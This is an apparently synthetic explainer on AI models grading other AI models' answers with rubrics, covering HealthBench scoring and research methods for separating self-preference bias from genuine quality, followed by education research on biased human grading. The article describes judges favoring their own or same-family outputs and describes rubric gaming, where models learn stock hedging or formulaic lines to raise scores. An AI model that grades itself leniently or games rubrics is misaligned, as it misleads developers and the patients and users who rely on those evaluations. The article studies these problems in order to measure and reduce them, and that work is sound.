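# Rubrics and self-preference when AI models grade AI outputs

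## How AI models grade AI answers with rubrics

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now grade much of what other language models write. Developers use the grades to compare models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), to check whether a new version beats the last one, and increasingly to train models. The model that grades an answer is called the judge, and the model that wrote it is called the generator. Sometimes they are the same model. A rubric is a written set of criteria, often with points for each, that a judge uses to grade an answer.

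AI models grade AI answers mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. A simple program can check answers to questions with one right answer, but people also ask chatbots for cover letters and medical advice, for which nobody can write an answer key. Older automatic measures score an answer by its similarity to a reference text, so they work poorly when many different answers would be good. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, argued for using a strong model instead. They gathered about 3,000 votes from experts and as many from ordinary users, and found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, agreed with the human choice more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, call model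 judging standard practice.

### One answer, three formats

Suppose a user writes that her father is 70, takes the blood thinner warfarin and has a sore knee, and asks whether he can take ibuprofen. A generator replies: "He should avoid ibuprofen if he can, because with warfarin it raises the risk of bleeding. Acetaminophen is the usual first choice for a sore knee. If that doesn't help, 400 mg of ibuprofen with food is fine." The last sentence undermines the correct warning in the first. How much this lowers the reply's grade depends a good deal on the grading format.

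In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. A reply with a bad last sentence should still easily beat a rival that reads "Yes, ibuprofen works well for sore knees, 400 mg with food," and the result won't show the flaw. Pairwise comparison has two other well-known problems: the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and the order of the answers affects judges' verdicts. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, showed judges the two similar answers, and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 24 percent. For this reason, researchers now usually run each comparison in both orders.

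In direct assessment, the judge reads a single answer, with no second answer to compare it to, and gives it a score, such as 6 out of 10. This scales to any number of models, but the scores are hard to interpret. Different judges may use different parts of the scale, and two answers with small but real differences can easily get the same score.

In rubric grading, the judge gets a list of criteria, such as "warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding," and decides whether the answer meets each one. A formula then turns the verdicts into a score. Anyone who doubts the score can look at the verdicts to see which criteria gained or lost points.

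Teachers had names for this difference long before AI judges existed. *Appropriate Criteria* (Brookhart, 2018), a review of rubrics in higher education, calls grading analytic when the grader considers the criteria one at a time, and holistic when the grader considers them all at once and makes a single decision. Analytic grading gives students better feedback, but holistic grading is quicker. Pairwise comparison and direct assessment are holistic in this sense, while rubric grading with a verdict per criterion is analytic.

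A researcher can show a judge the full list of criteria but ask for only one overall score, rather than a verdict on each criterion. This is still holistic grading, even though the judge sees a rubric. If a study reports that "the rubric" helped, it matters whether the help came from the wording of the criteria or from requiring the judge to rule on each one.

Brookhart distinguishes rubrics, which describe several levels of quality for each criterion, from checklists of yes-or-no items. Most of what AI researchers call rubrics would be checklists with points by that standard, so findings about classroom rubrics may not hold for them.

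### From verdicts to a score

Here is an invented rubric for the warfarin question, with the verdicts a careful judge would give.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +10 | Yes | +10 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | +7 | No | 0 |
| Suggests acetaminophen as an alternative | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Uses language a layperson can follow | +3 | Yes | +3 |
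| Presents a dose of ibuprofen as safe to take with warfarin | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The usual score adds up the points of every criterion the answer meets and divides by the most points an answer could earn. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) writes it out for HealthBench, a medical benchmark:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the point value of criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator includes only the criteria with positive point values. The reply earns 10 + 5 + 3 − 8 = 10 points out of a possible 25, so its score is 0.40.

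A negative criterion describes a fault, so "met" means that the fault is present. A lenient judge therefore marks positive criteria as met too often (a false pass) and negative criteria as met too rarely. If the judge overlooks the dangerous dose, the reply's score rises from 0.40 to 0.72. If it also treats "usual first choice" as a form of professional advice and passes the second criterion, the reply gets a perfect 1.00.

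Scores can also fall below zero. The rival answer, which simply recommends 400 mg, earns 3 points for plain language and loses 8, for a score of −0.20. Researchers disagree on how to handle negative scores. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning* says the official HealthBench procedure averages over all conversations before limiting the mean to between 0 and 1. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that limits each answer's score to that range before averaging. For the two invented answers, the first method gives a mean of 0.10 and the second gives 0.20. Comparing published scores therefore requires knowing which method produced them.

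With a weighted sum, an answer's strengths can offset its faults, so clear prose can recover some of the points lost for a dangerous dose. Other designs limit this. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses 30 unweighted yes-or-no criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. An answer that meets exactly 10 gets 1/21 of full credit, and each further criterion adds another 1/21. The threshold is based on answers that physicians wrote to 285 of the cases, which met an average of 10.19 criteria when other physicians graded them. Because practicing physicians wrote these answers, the low average suggests that a long rubric can require a good deal more than a competent answer normally contains.

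### HealthBench

Researchers who study rubric grading often return to HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 distinct grading criteria. Some conversations are a single user message and others have several turns, but all end with a user message that the generator must answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* counts 26 medical specialties and 49 languages.

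HealthBench's criteria come from 262 physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that they had practiced in 60 countries, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that they contributed over 11 months. Zheng, Li and colleagues write that models generated most of the conversations, which OpenAI then filtered for quality. The median conversation has 11 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. OpenAI's own model GPT-4.1 judges each criterion separately and, as Pombal and colleagues note, does not see the points. OpenAI checked the model's verdicts against physicians'.

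Ravichandran and colleagues, who tested their medical assistant on HealthBench, describe how OpenAI organized the benchmark. Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes: emergency referrals, context-seeking (asking for missing details), global health, health data tasks, fitting the language to the user's expertise, responding under uncertainty, and depth of response. Each rubric criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, and instruction following. A subset called HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 especially difficult conversations.

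One example shows how much a single behavior can affect a score. A clinician writes that a patient with hemophilia has a joint bleed that won't stop and falling blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and it subtracts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call anyone, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, or −0.12. An opening line telling the clinician to call the rapid response team would have raised the score to 17 out of 25, or 0.68. The physicians may well have been right to give calling for help this much weight, because it probably matters most in this case. But a model could learn to write that sentence everywhere because it adds so much to the score.

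*InclusionMed* (2026) reports that a later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, adjusts the score for answer length before averaging. A long answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion than a short one, so some correction for length seems sensible.

### How researchers noticed self-preference

In HealthBench, an OpenAI model grades OpenAI's own models along with other developers' models, so it may favor OpenAI's. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants, beyond any leniency it shows toward all answers. Family preference is the same bias toward models from the judge's own developer or lineage.

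Researchers saw signs of self-preference almost as soon as they began using models as judges. In their 2023 paper, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared how often models won under AI judges and under human ones. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 percent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The researchers borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology but did not claim to have found it. They had little data, and some judges favored other models too. A controlled experiment would have required rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that.

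The same year, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. Sixteen models answered 50 questions and then judged the answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. When the models' names were hidden, GPT-4 preferred its own answer in 78 percent of comparisons and ChatGPT in 58 percent. Random picks would give 24 percent, apparently because a choice had to be the same in both orders to count. Several smaller models scored near or below that baseline. When the researchers showed the real names, GPT-4's figure dropped to 6 percent, perhaps because the order of the answers then influenced its choices more.

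These numbers don't prove that GPT-4 favors its own answers, because it was probably the best of the sixteen models and a fair judge would also have picked its answers often. Koo and colleagues make the same point about ChatGPT, and *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises it as a general objection to measuring self-preference by how highly a judge scores itself.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used a stricter definition: a judge shows self-preference when it scores its own text higher although human raters find the texts equally good. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 summarize news articles and judge the summaries. Because they lacked human ratings, they looked at pairs of judges, each comparing its own summaries with the other's. If both judges respond only to quality, the shares of preference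 they give themselves should add up to 1. The sum was above 1 for every pair, so at least one judge in each pair was biased toward its own summaries, though the sum alone can't show which. The same paper linked the bias to a model's ability to recognize its own writing. Later that year, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared eight models and again found a strong bias in GPT-4.

All of this work used pairwise comparisons or overall ratings. None of it used separate verdicts on a rubric.

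Self-preference matters for rankings because the leading models often score close together, so a small bonus from a biased judge can change their order. A judge that agrees with humans 80 percent of the time can still have this effect, because its disagreements could be noise or could mostly favor one company's models. The damage could build up in training, where developers now use rubric scores as rewards. Pombal and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a model that learns from its own grades learns to produce answers it scores higher, without getting better at the task.

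Grading against a rubric should plausibly reduce self-preference, because the judge doesn't have to compare its own answer with a rival's or score it on a vague scale. A question like "does the answer mention acetaminophen?" also leaves little room for interpretation. But many HealthBench criteria require more judgment, such as "uses language a layperson can follow." A judge that gives its own answer the benefit of the doubt on each of these could still inflate the total.

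Once the criteria are fixed, a developer can train the answering model to meet them, and the model may learn to raise its rubric score without a matching rise in quality, which is called rubric gaming. In medicine, the most likely form is caution. Ravichandran and colleagues print a HealthBench example about a headache of unknown cause that gives 5 points for hedging and 5 for recommending professional advice. A model can earn both with a stock paragraph. Rubric writers know about this problem, and the physicians behind *ClinConsensus* worked from a list of example criteria that includes one against replacing substance with "please consult a physician." Experiments can test whether such criteria are enough or whether fixed rubrics still produce cautious or gamed answers.

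## How researchers tell favoritism from a better answer

A judge that often picks its own answers may do so simply because they are better, as GPT-4's probably were in the early studies. To distinguish this from bias, researchers need an estimate of the answers' quality that doesn't come from the judge they are testing. Their methods differ mainly in where they get that estimate.

### Why a high self-win rate proves little

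The most reliable estimates come from questions with a right answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used math problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from a very small Llama to GPT-4o. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

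The raw measure is the self-preference ratio:

$$\text{SPR} = \frac{\text{comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer}}{\text{all comparisons}}$$

Models that did better on the tasks also picked themselves more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. That looks like growing bias, except that the better models were also more accurate judges (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90). Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore split the self-votes, using only questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct:

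$$\text{legitimate share} = \frac{\text{judge picks its own answer, and it is correct}}{\text{judge picks its own answer}}$$

$$\text{HSPP} = \frac{\text{judge picks its own answer, and it is wrong}}{\text{judge's own answer is wrong}}$$

Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the test, picked its own answer in 55 percent of all comparisons on MATH500. Among the comparisons where only one answer was correct, its own answer was the correct one in about 97 percent of the cases where it picked itself. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still picked that answer 86 percent of the time. This last rate is called the harmful self-preference propensity (HSPP).

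These two figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one of the pair. Suppose a judge's own answer is right on 95 of 100 such questions, and it picks itself on 93 of those 95. On the other five, it picks its own wrong answer four times. Then 93 of its 97 self-votes are legitimate (96 percent), but its HSPP is 80 percent. This bias does little damage when the judge is compared with much weaker models, but it can change the winner when the other model is of similar strength, because the judge's answer is then the wrong one far more often.

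### False passes against known verdicts

Pombal and colleagues adapted this measure to rubrics. They needed criteria that a program can check, so they took formatting instructions such as "no commas" from a benchmark called IFEval, and 5,685 software tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The program's verdict shows which criteria an answer really fails. For a judge $J$ and a generator $G$, the overestimation rate is the share of those failures that the judge passes anyway:

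$$O(J,G) = \frac{\text{criteria that } G \text{ fails and } J \text{ marks as met}}{\text{criteria that } G \text{ fails}}$$

A high rate on its own answers could simply mean that the judge is lenient. The measure of bias is therefore a ratio, with the judge's average rate for unrelated models in the denominator:

$$\text{HSPP ratio} = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated } G}$$

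If a judge's own answers fail 200 criteria and it wrongly marks 30 of them as passed, its rate is 15 percent. If it wrongly passes 10 percent of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that passes 60 percent of every model's failures is very inaccurate, but its ratio is 1 because it doesn't favor its own answers. Pombal and colleagues leave other models from the judge's family out of the denominator, since family preference would inflate it. To measure family preference, they replace the judge's own rate in the numerator with the rate for those models.

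A second version converts every kind of score into wins, ties and losses between answers, so that rubric grading can be compared with other formats. It then counts how often the judge gives a win or a tie to an answer that should have lost.

Ratios are hard to interpret when the denominator is small. On the software tests, GPT-5 got 97 percent of its verdicts right, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as other models'. A judge that accurate makes few mistakes about any model, so a small difference in rates can produce a large ratio. For example, a judge that passes 2 percent of its own failures and 0.1 percent of others' has a ratio of 20, but it inflates its own score far less than a judge with rates of 30 and 20 percent, whose ratio is 1.5. A reader who wants to know how much the bias changes a ranking therefore needs the two rates as well as the ratio. Few mistakes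 can also make the estimate imprecise. On the formatting instructions, GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53, so the data fit a strong bias in either direction.

Most rubrics contain criteria that no program can check. For HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models from five families as the reference, in place of known verdicts. Those families include the judges' own, so the reference probably shares some of the judges' bias. The researchers note that using it leads them to underestimate self-preference.

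### One answer, many judges

Another approach, which doesn't require correct verdicts, tests whether a judge rates its own answer higher than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then scored all eight answers from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked them from best to worst. The answers were shown without names and in random order.

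Their main measure is Answer Rank Bias. If $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, and there are $J$ judges, then

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

The first term is the average rank from outside judges, and the second is the rank from the model that wrote the answer. If the seven outside judges rank an answer 3rd, 4th, 4th, 5th, 5th, 6th and 8th, for an average of 5, and the model that wrote it ranks it 3rd, the bias is +2 places. All eight judges rank the same text, so its quality cancels out. A weak model can rank its own answer sixth and still show bias if the other judges all rank it last.

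Answer Score Bias makes the same comparison with rubric scores, where $s_{kqj}$ is the average of judge $k$'s five scores:

$$B_{jq} = s_{jqj} - \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} s_{kqj}$$

If a judge gives its own answer 4.5 and the outside judges average 4.0, the result is +0.5. But a judge that gives every answer an extra half point would get the same result without favoring itself. Ranks avoid this problem because each judge must assign exactly one first place, one second place and so on. Ansari and colleagues also report an Own-Answer Win Rate, the share of rivals that a judge ranks below itself. This is the raw self-win rate again and, as they point out, it doesn't hold quality constant.

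Ranks have a smaller flaw, because moving one answer up pushes others down. If eight judges agree on everything except that each puts its own answer first, the best answer gets first place from its own judge and second place from the other seven. That judge then shows a bias of +1, even though it ranked its answer correctly. Averaged over all eight judges, this effect adds only a seventh to the true shift, so it can't account for the average of 1.22 places that Ansari and colleagues found.

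The outside judges' preferences are a more serious concern. If all eight models overrate long, confident answers, that shared preference cancels out along with quality, and the method misses it. One of the seven outside judges also comes from the same developer as the model it is judging. If it favors that model's answers, it raises the outside average and makes the bias look smaller. An unusual preference makes the bias look larger. A judge that values brevity and writes briefly will rank its own answers higher than the panel does, even if it would do the same for any brief answer. This distorts a leaderboard just as much as favoritism does, but it has a different cause and needs a different fix.

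### Equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used only pairs of equally good answers, so the judge had no reason based on quality to choose its own. Twenty models each answered 100 everyday requests, and two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by 0.25 or less. For example, when asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both suggested tying a bag of vinegar around it. Their answers count as equal because their average scores were 9.25 and 9.375.

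The judge sees each pair in both orders. Let $\rho$ be the share of equal pairs in which it picks its own answer both times. To correct for its other habits, Yang and colleagues also show it equal pairs that other models wrote, name one answer in each pair the target, and let $\rho^{\text{null}}$ be the share in which the judge picks the target both times. Then

$$\text{SPB} = \rho - \rho^{\text{null}}$$

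LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1 percent of equal pairs and the target in 43.4 percent, a bias of about +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3 percent and the target in 42.2 percent, a bias of −0.23, so it favored other models' answers over its own.

The subtraction probably removes less of a judge's general preference for length or style than Yang and colleagues argue. Their formula counts each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the target, and the judge can pick only one of them. So $\rho^{\text{null}}$ is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, and it can't exceed 0.5. A judge that prefers numbered steps and also writes in them will often pick its own answers, but its baseline still can't rise above 0.5, so the preference for numbered steps will count as self-preference.

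The baseline corrects for indecision. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.007 on both measures because it changed its verdict almost every time the order changed. We can't learn anything about such a judge from a bias near zero. Yang and colleagues therefore also test each judge on pairs at least 2.5 points apart, and consider a judge unfit if it gets fewer than 80 percent of them right.

The method also relies on two models to decide which answers are equal. Their scores correlated at 0.66, and over half the time they scored the same answer more than 0.25 apart, a larger gap than the method allows between "equal" answers. Averaging the scores helps, and three human experts who sorted 1,000 answers by quality agreed with the method on about 80 percent of deliberately close pairs. But the remaining errors may not cancel out. When a strong and a weak model get the same noisy score, the strong model's answer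 is more likely to be the better one, so strong models will look more biased than they are. The twenty models also include two Gemma models from Google, which makes Gemini. If Gemini overrates their answers, the method will treat those answers as equal to better ones, and the Gemma models will look less biased than they are.

The approach is cheap, at least. The scoring cost $77.81, and Yang and colleagues estimate that human scores would have cost at least $5,000.

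### Gold judgments and regression

Researchers can also compare how often a judge picks its own answers with how often other graders pick them. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 vote on each pair of answers and called the result the gold judgment. Their DBG score ("difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is the judge's win rate for itself minus its win rate under the gold judgment. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3 percent of the wins, while the gold judgment gave it 54.5 percent. Its DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, so if anything it underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's verdicts only with Llama's, which gave Qwen 50.0 percent, might have suggested that Qwen was favoring itself.

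The theory behind the score treats each choice as a matter of probability. If $\delta$ is how much better the judge's answer is, $b$ is the judge's bias, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, then

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all requests. The formula shows why the choice of opponent matters. With evenly matched answers ($\delta = 0$), a bias of 0.4 raises the judge's win rate for itself from 50 to about 60 percent. With a much better answer ($\delta = 3$), the same bias raises it from 95.3 to 96.8 percent. So DBG scores are comparable only between judges whose opponents were about equally well matched.

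The gold judgments are also less reliable than their name suggests. On 100 pairs that humans also compared, the stronger model's win rate was 66 percent according to the gold judges and 63 percent according to the humans, but the two groups agreed on only 74 percent of the pairs.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the reference and a regression to separate bias from leniency. A judge that is half a point more generous than humans to everyone isn't favoring itself, but a simple comparison with human scores would suggest that it is. In slightly simplified notation, they model the score that judge $j$ gives an answer as

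$$\text{score} = \alpha + \ell_j + m_j Q + \gamma_j\,\text{own} + \lambda_j\,\text{family} + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

Here $Q$ is the human score, $\ell_j$ is the judge's leniency, $m_j$ is how closely its scores follow the human ones, and $\gamma_j$ is its self-preference. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if a related model did. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for the quality being scored (such as completeness), and random error. In the paper's simulated example, $m_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25, and the other terms are zero. If humans score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

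The researchers fitted this statistical model to nine models' answers to 596 prompts. Three trained annotators scored each answer. The two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favored answers from other models in their own families.

Using human scores avoids relying on another model to measure quality, but these scores were noisy. The annotators' average agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That scale can understate agreement when most answers get similar scores, and all three annotators did give the same score 81 percent of the time. Still, if they missed real differences in quality, the regression may have counted some of a good model's advantage as self-preference. That could explain the results for GPT-4o and Claude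 3.5 Sonnet, but probably not the result for the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The regression also doesn't account for answers that every AI judge overrates. If all the judges rate GPT-4o's style higher than humans do, the regression counts GPT-4o's own overrating as self-preference, whereas in Answer Rank Bias it would cancel out.

### Judges are worst at questions they get wrong

A model that can't solve a problem is probably also bad at telling a right solution from a wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies overlooked this. HSPP counts votes for the judge's own wrong answers, so it covers only questions the judge got wrong, where the judge's verdicts are least reliable. Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student taking a multiple-choice exam on problems the student couldn't have solved unaided.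 If such a judge picks at random, half its votes will go to its own wrong answer, and the same would be true if another model had written that answer.

A judge that picks winners at random can get a high DBG score if its own answers rarely deserve to win. Chen, Wang and colleagues found a score of +41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and only +2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B, and concluded that larger models are less biased. But the 0.5B model was up against Llama 3.1 70B, so its answers must have deserved to win very rarely. If they deserved to win 8 percent of the time and the model picked at random, it would choose itself 50 percent of the time and score +42.

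Random errors can also hide in a score of zero. Roytburg and colleagues write the difference between a judge's self-votes and the reference as

$$\text{bias} = (1 - A)\,I - A\,(1 - L)$$

where $A$ is how often the judge's answer really is better, $I$ is its average probability of voting for its own answer when that answer is worse, and $L$ is the same when it is better. If $A$ is 0.6, $I$ is 0.3 and $L$ is 0.8, the two terms are both 0.12 and the bias is zero, although the judge often votes for its own worse answers. For this reason they concentrate on $I$.

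Their control replaces the judge's answer with a stand-in. On each question where the judge's answer $o_J$ was worse than a rival's answer $o_R$, they look for another model's answer $o_K$ that was also worse than $o_R$. The judge then compares the stand-in with the same rival. If $s_J(x, y)$ is the judge's probability of voting for $x$ over $y$, the remaining self-preference is

$$\Delta = s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)$$

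A judge that is merely confused should treat both losing answers alike, so $\Delta$ should be about zero. When several stand-ins were available, the researchers averaged over them. They reran four earlier studies this way, including both 2025 papers by Chen and co-authors and the summarization experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, for 37,448 comparisons in all. The table shows some of the results.

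| Judge | Task | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for another model's losing answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Everyday requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Everyday requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Knowledge questions | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Math problems | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
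| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B does look like a coin flipper. Its apparent self-preference disappears completely, while Gemma 2 9B keeps more than half of its own.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6 percent of measured self-preference to judges' unreliability. For each judge and task, they calculate the percentage by which the vote for the judge's own losing answer falls once they subtract the vote for the stand-in. They then take the plain average over 50 such combinations, leaving out the news summaries. In absolute terms, the average vote falls from about 39 percent to about 5 percentage points. When the stand-in gets the larger vote, the difference is negative and the drop is more than 100 percent, which pulls the average drop up.

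The 89.6 percent figure is better read as a sign that judges would have made most of these mistakes anyway, whoever had written the losing answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* says in its lay summary that the mark of true self-preference is absent in that share of reported instances. In the paper's own table, though, 28 of 54 combinations of judge and task still show a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answers.

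The self-preference that remains after the control is uneven, and some of it is large. Seven of the eleven judges still favored themselves on the knowledge questions, but only two of eleven did on math. All three judges tested on translation still favored themselves, as did all three tested on truthfulness. Larger models, especially Qwen models, tend to keep more of the bias. The control also changes which judges look worst. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of voting for its own losing answers, but the largest remaining preference for itself. Its remaining 20-point preference on the math problems is less certain because it is based on only 20 wrong answers.

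The control has weaknesses too. Two answers can both lose to the same rival without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by comparing the judges' win rates with those of their stand-ins, and found a correlation of 0.85. They also tried using only stand-ins that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, because a judge that repeats its mistake when grading should favor any answer that shares it. With this restriction, Qwen2.5-72B's average excess across math, knowledge and programming fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points. Some of its apparent favoritism was therefore probably a preference for its final answers, whoever wrote them.

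For open-ended tasks, other models again decide which answer is worse. GPT-5, which has the same developer as GPT-4, judged the news summaries. If GPT-5 ranked GPT-4's summaries below a rival's only when they were clearly worse, GPT-4's losing summaries would be worse than the stand-ins' losing ones, which could explain the odd negative result in the table.

The control also casts doubt on one proposed remedy, having judges reason step by step before they vote. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges vote for their own wrong answers less often when they do this, and least often when they are models built for long reasoning. When Roytburg and colleagues tested ordinary step-by-step reasoning against stand-ins, the results were mixed. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B's excess on the knowledge questions fell from 17 points to 10, but Qwen2.5-14B's excess on the math problems rose from slightly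 below zero to 18 points. Reasoning may make some judges more accurate about everyone's answers, which lowers HSPP without making them fairer.

The same objection applies to rubric grading. A model that misreads an instruction while writing may misread it again while grading, and pass an answer that fails. It would then wrongly pass its own answers more often than those of models that failed other instructions. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists when they control for task difficulty and judge quality, which partly answers the objection. The closest equivalent of the stand-in test would compare a judge's verdicts on two answers that fail the same criterion, one written by the judge and one by another model.

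## What education research shows about graders and students

Education researchers have an advantage over researchers who study AI judges, because they can hide who wrote the work. They give graders identical essays and change only what the graders believe about the student, so any systematic difference in the grades comes from that belief. Malouff and Thorsteinsson (2016), in *Bias in grading*, pooled 20 such experiments with 1,935 graders. The graders learned something irrelevant about the student, such as race, an educational difficulty, an unattractive face or poor earlier work. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations, or 3.6 points on a test where grades have a standard deviation of 10 points. No kind of information had a significantly larger effect than the others, and the bias was about as strong for university work as for primary school work.

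Graders are biased, but for a long time hardly anyone checked whether rubrics help. Jackson (2016) wrote in *The Influence of Implicit and Explicit Gender Bias on Grading* that no study had yet tested whether rubrics reduce biased grading.

### One story with two names

In *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, Quinn (2021) ran an experiment with 1,549 American teachers of preschool through 12th grade. In a web survey, each teacher read a short handwritten story about a weekend, supposedly by a boy in the fall of second grade. Teachers were randomly given one of two versions, which differed only in whether the boy's brother was called Dashawn, suggesting a Black family, or Connor, suggesting a white one.

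The teachers first rated the story on a seven-step scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level," with no explanation of what grade level meant. About 35 percent of those who read the Connor version rated it at grade level or above, compared with about 30 percent for the Dashawn version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points.

The same teachers then rated the story again with a rubric, on a new screen that didn't let them go back. The rubric had four levels: the story fails to recount an event, attempts to recount one, recounts one with some detail, or gives a well-elaborated recount. This time about 37 percent chose one of the top two levels, whichever name they had seen.

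The gap on the first scale came mainly from white teachers (about 8 points) and from women (7 points). Quinn calls these subgroup results exploratory. He also measured the teachers' racial attitudes with direct questions and a timed test of how quickly they associated faces with words like "intelligent." Neither measure was related to how much a teacher's grades depended on the name, although only 675 teachers produced a valid score on the timed test.

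A likely explanation is that the two scales require different judgments. A teacher deciding whether a story is at grade level has to imagine what second graders can usually do, and her expectations about this particular boy can easily affect her answer. She only has to read the story to decide whether it recounts an event with some detail.

But every teacher used the rubric second, so a second look alone might have narrowed the gap. The order could also have had the opposite effect, since a teacher who had just called the story below grade level may have carried that opinion over to the rubric. Giving half the teachers the rubric first would have shown whether the order mattered.

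One scale also had seven steps and the other four, and Quinn says he can't rule out that this affected the result. That is plausible, since Reibel (2022), in *Cognitive Bias in the Rubric Evaluation of Student Performance*, cites work by Rivera and Tilcsik to argue that more steps can mean more bias and that shortening the scale can help.

Most importantly for AI grading, Quinn's rubric had only one criterion, so the teachers never had to combine verdicts or keep one from influencing the next. His result shows the effect of replacing a vague question with a specific one, which is only part of what a HealthBench rubric with 11 criteria does.

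The estimates are also imprecise. If half the teachers saw each version, the margin of error on either gap is roughly 4.7 points, so the gap on the vague scale is only just distinguishable from zero, and the data are compatible with a rubric gap of two or three points.

Reibel's own experiment used a fuller rubric. Teachers graded an essay on a four-level scale with criteria for thesis, evidence and sophistication, while Reibel varied the student's implied race and the background information in a "learning profile." He found no racial bias. But the teachers' grades depended on what the profile led them to expect, and they applied different standards for mastery to different students. All the teachers had the rubric, so the experiment can't show whether it prevented racial bias or whether there would have been none anyway. It does show that expectations about a student's ability can affect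 grades even when a rubric has several criteria.

### Do rubrics make graders agree?

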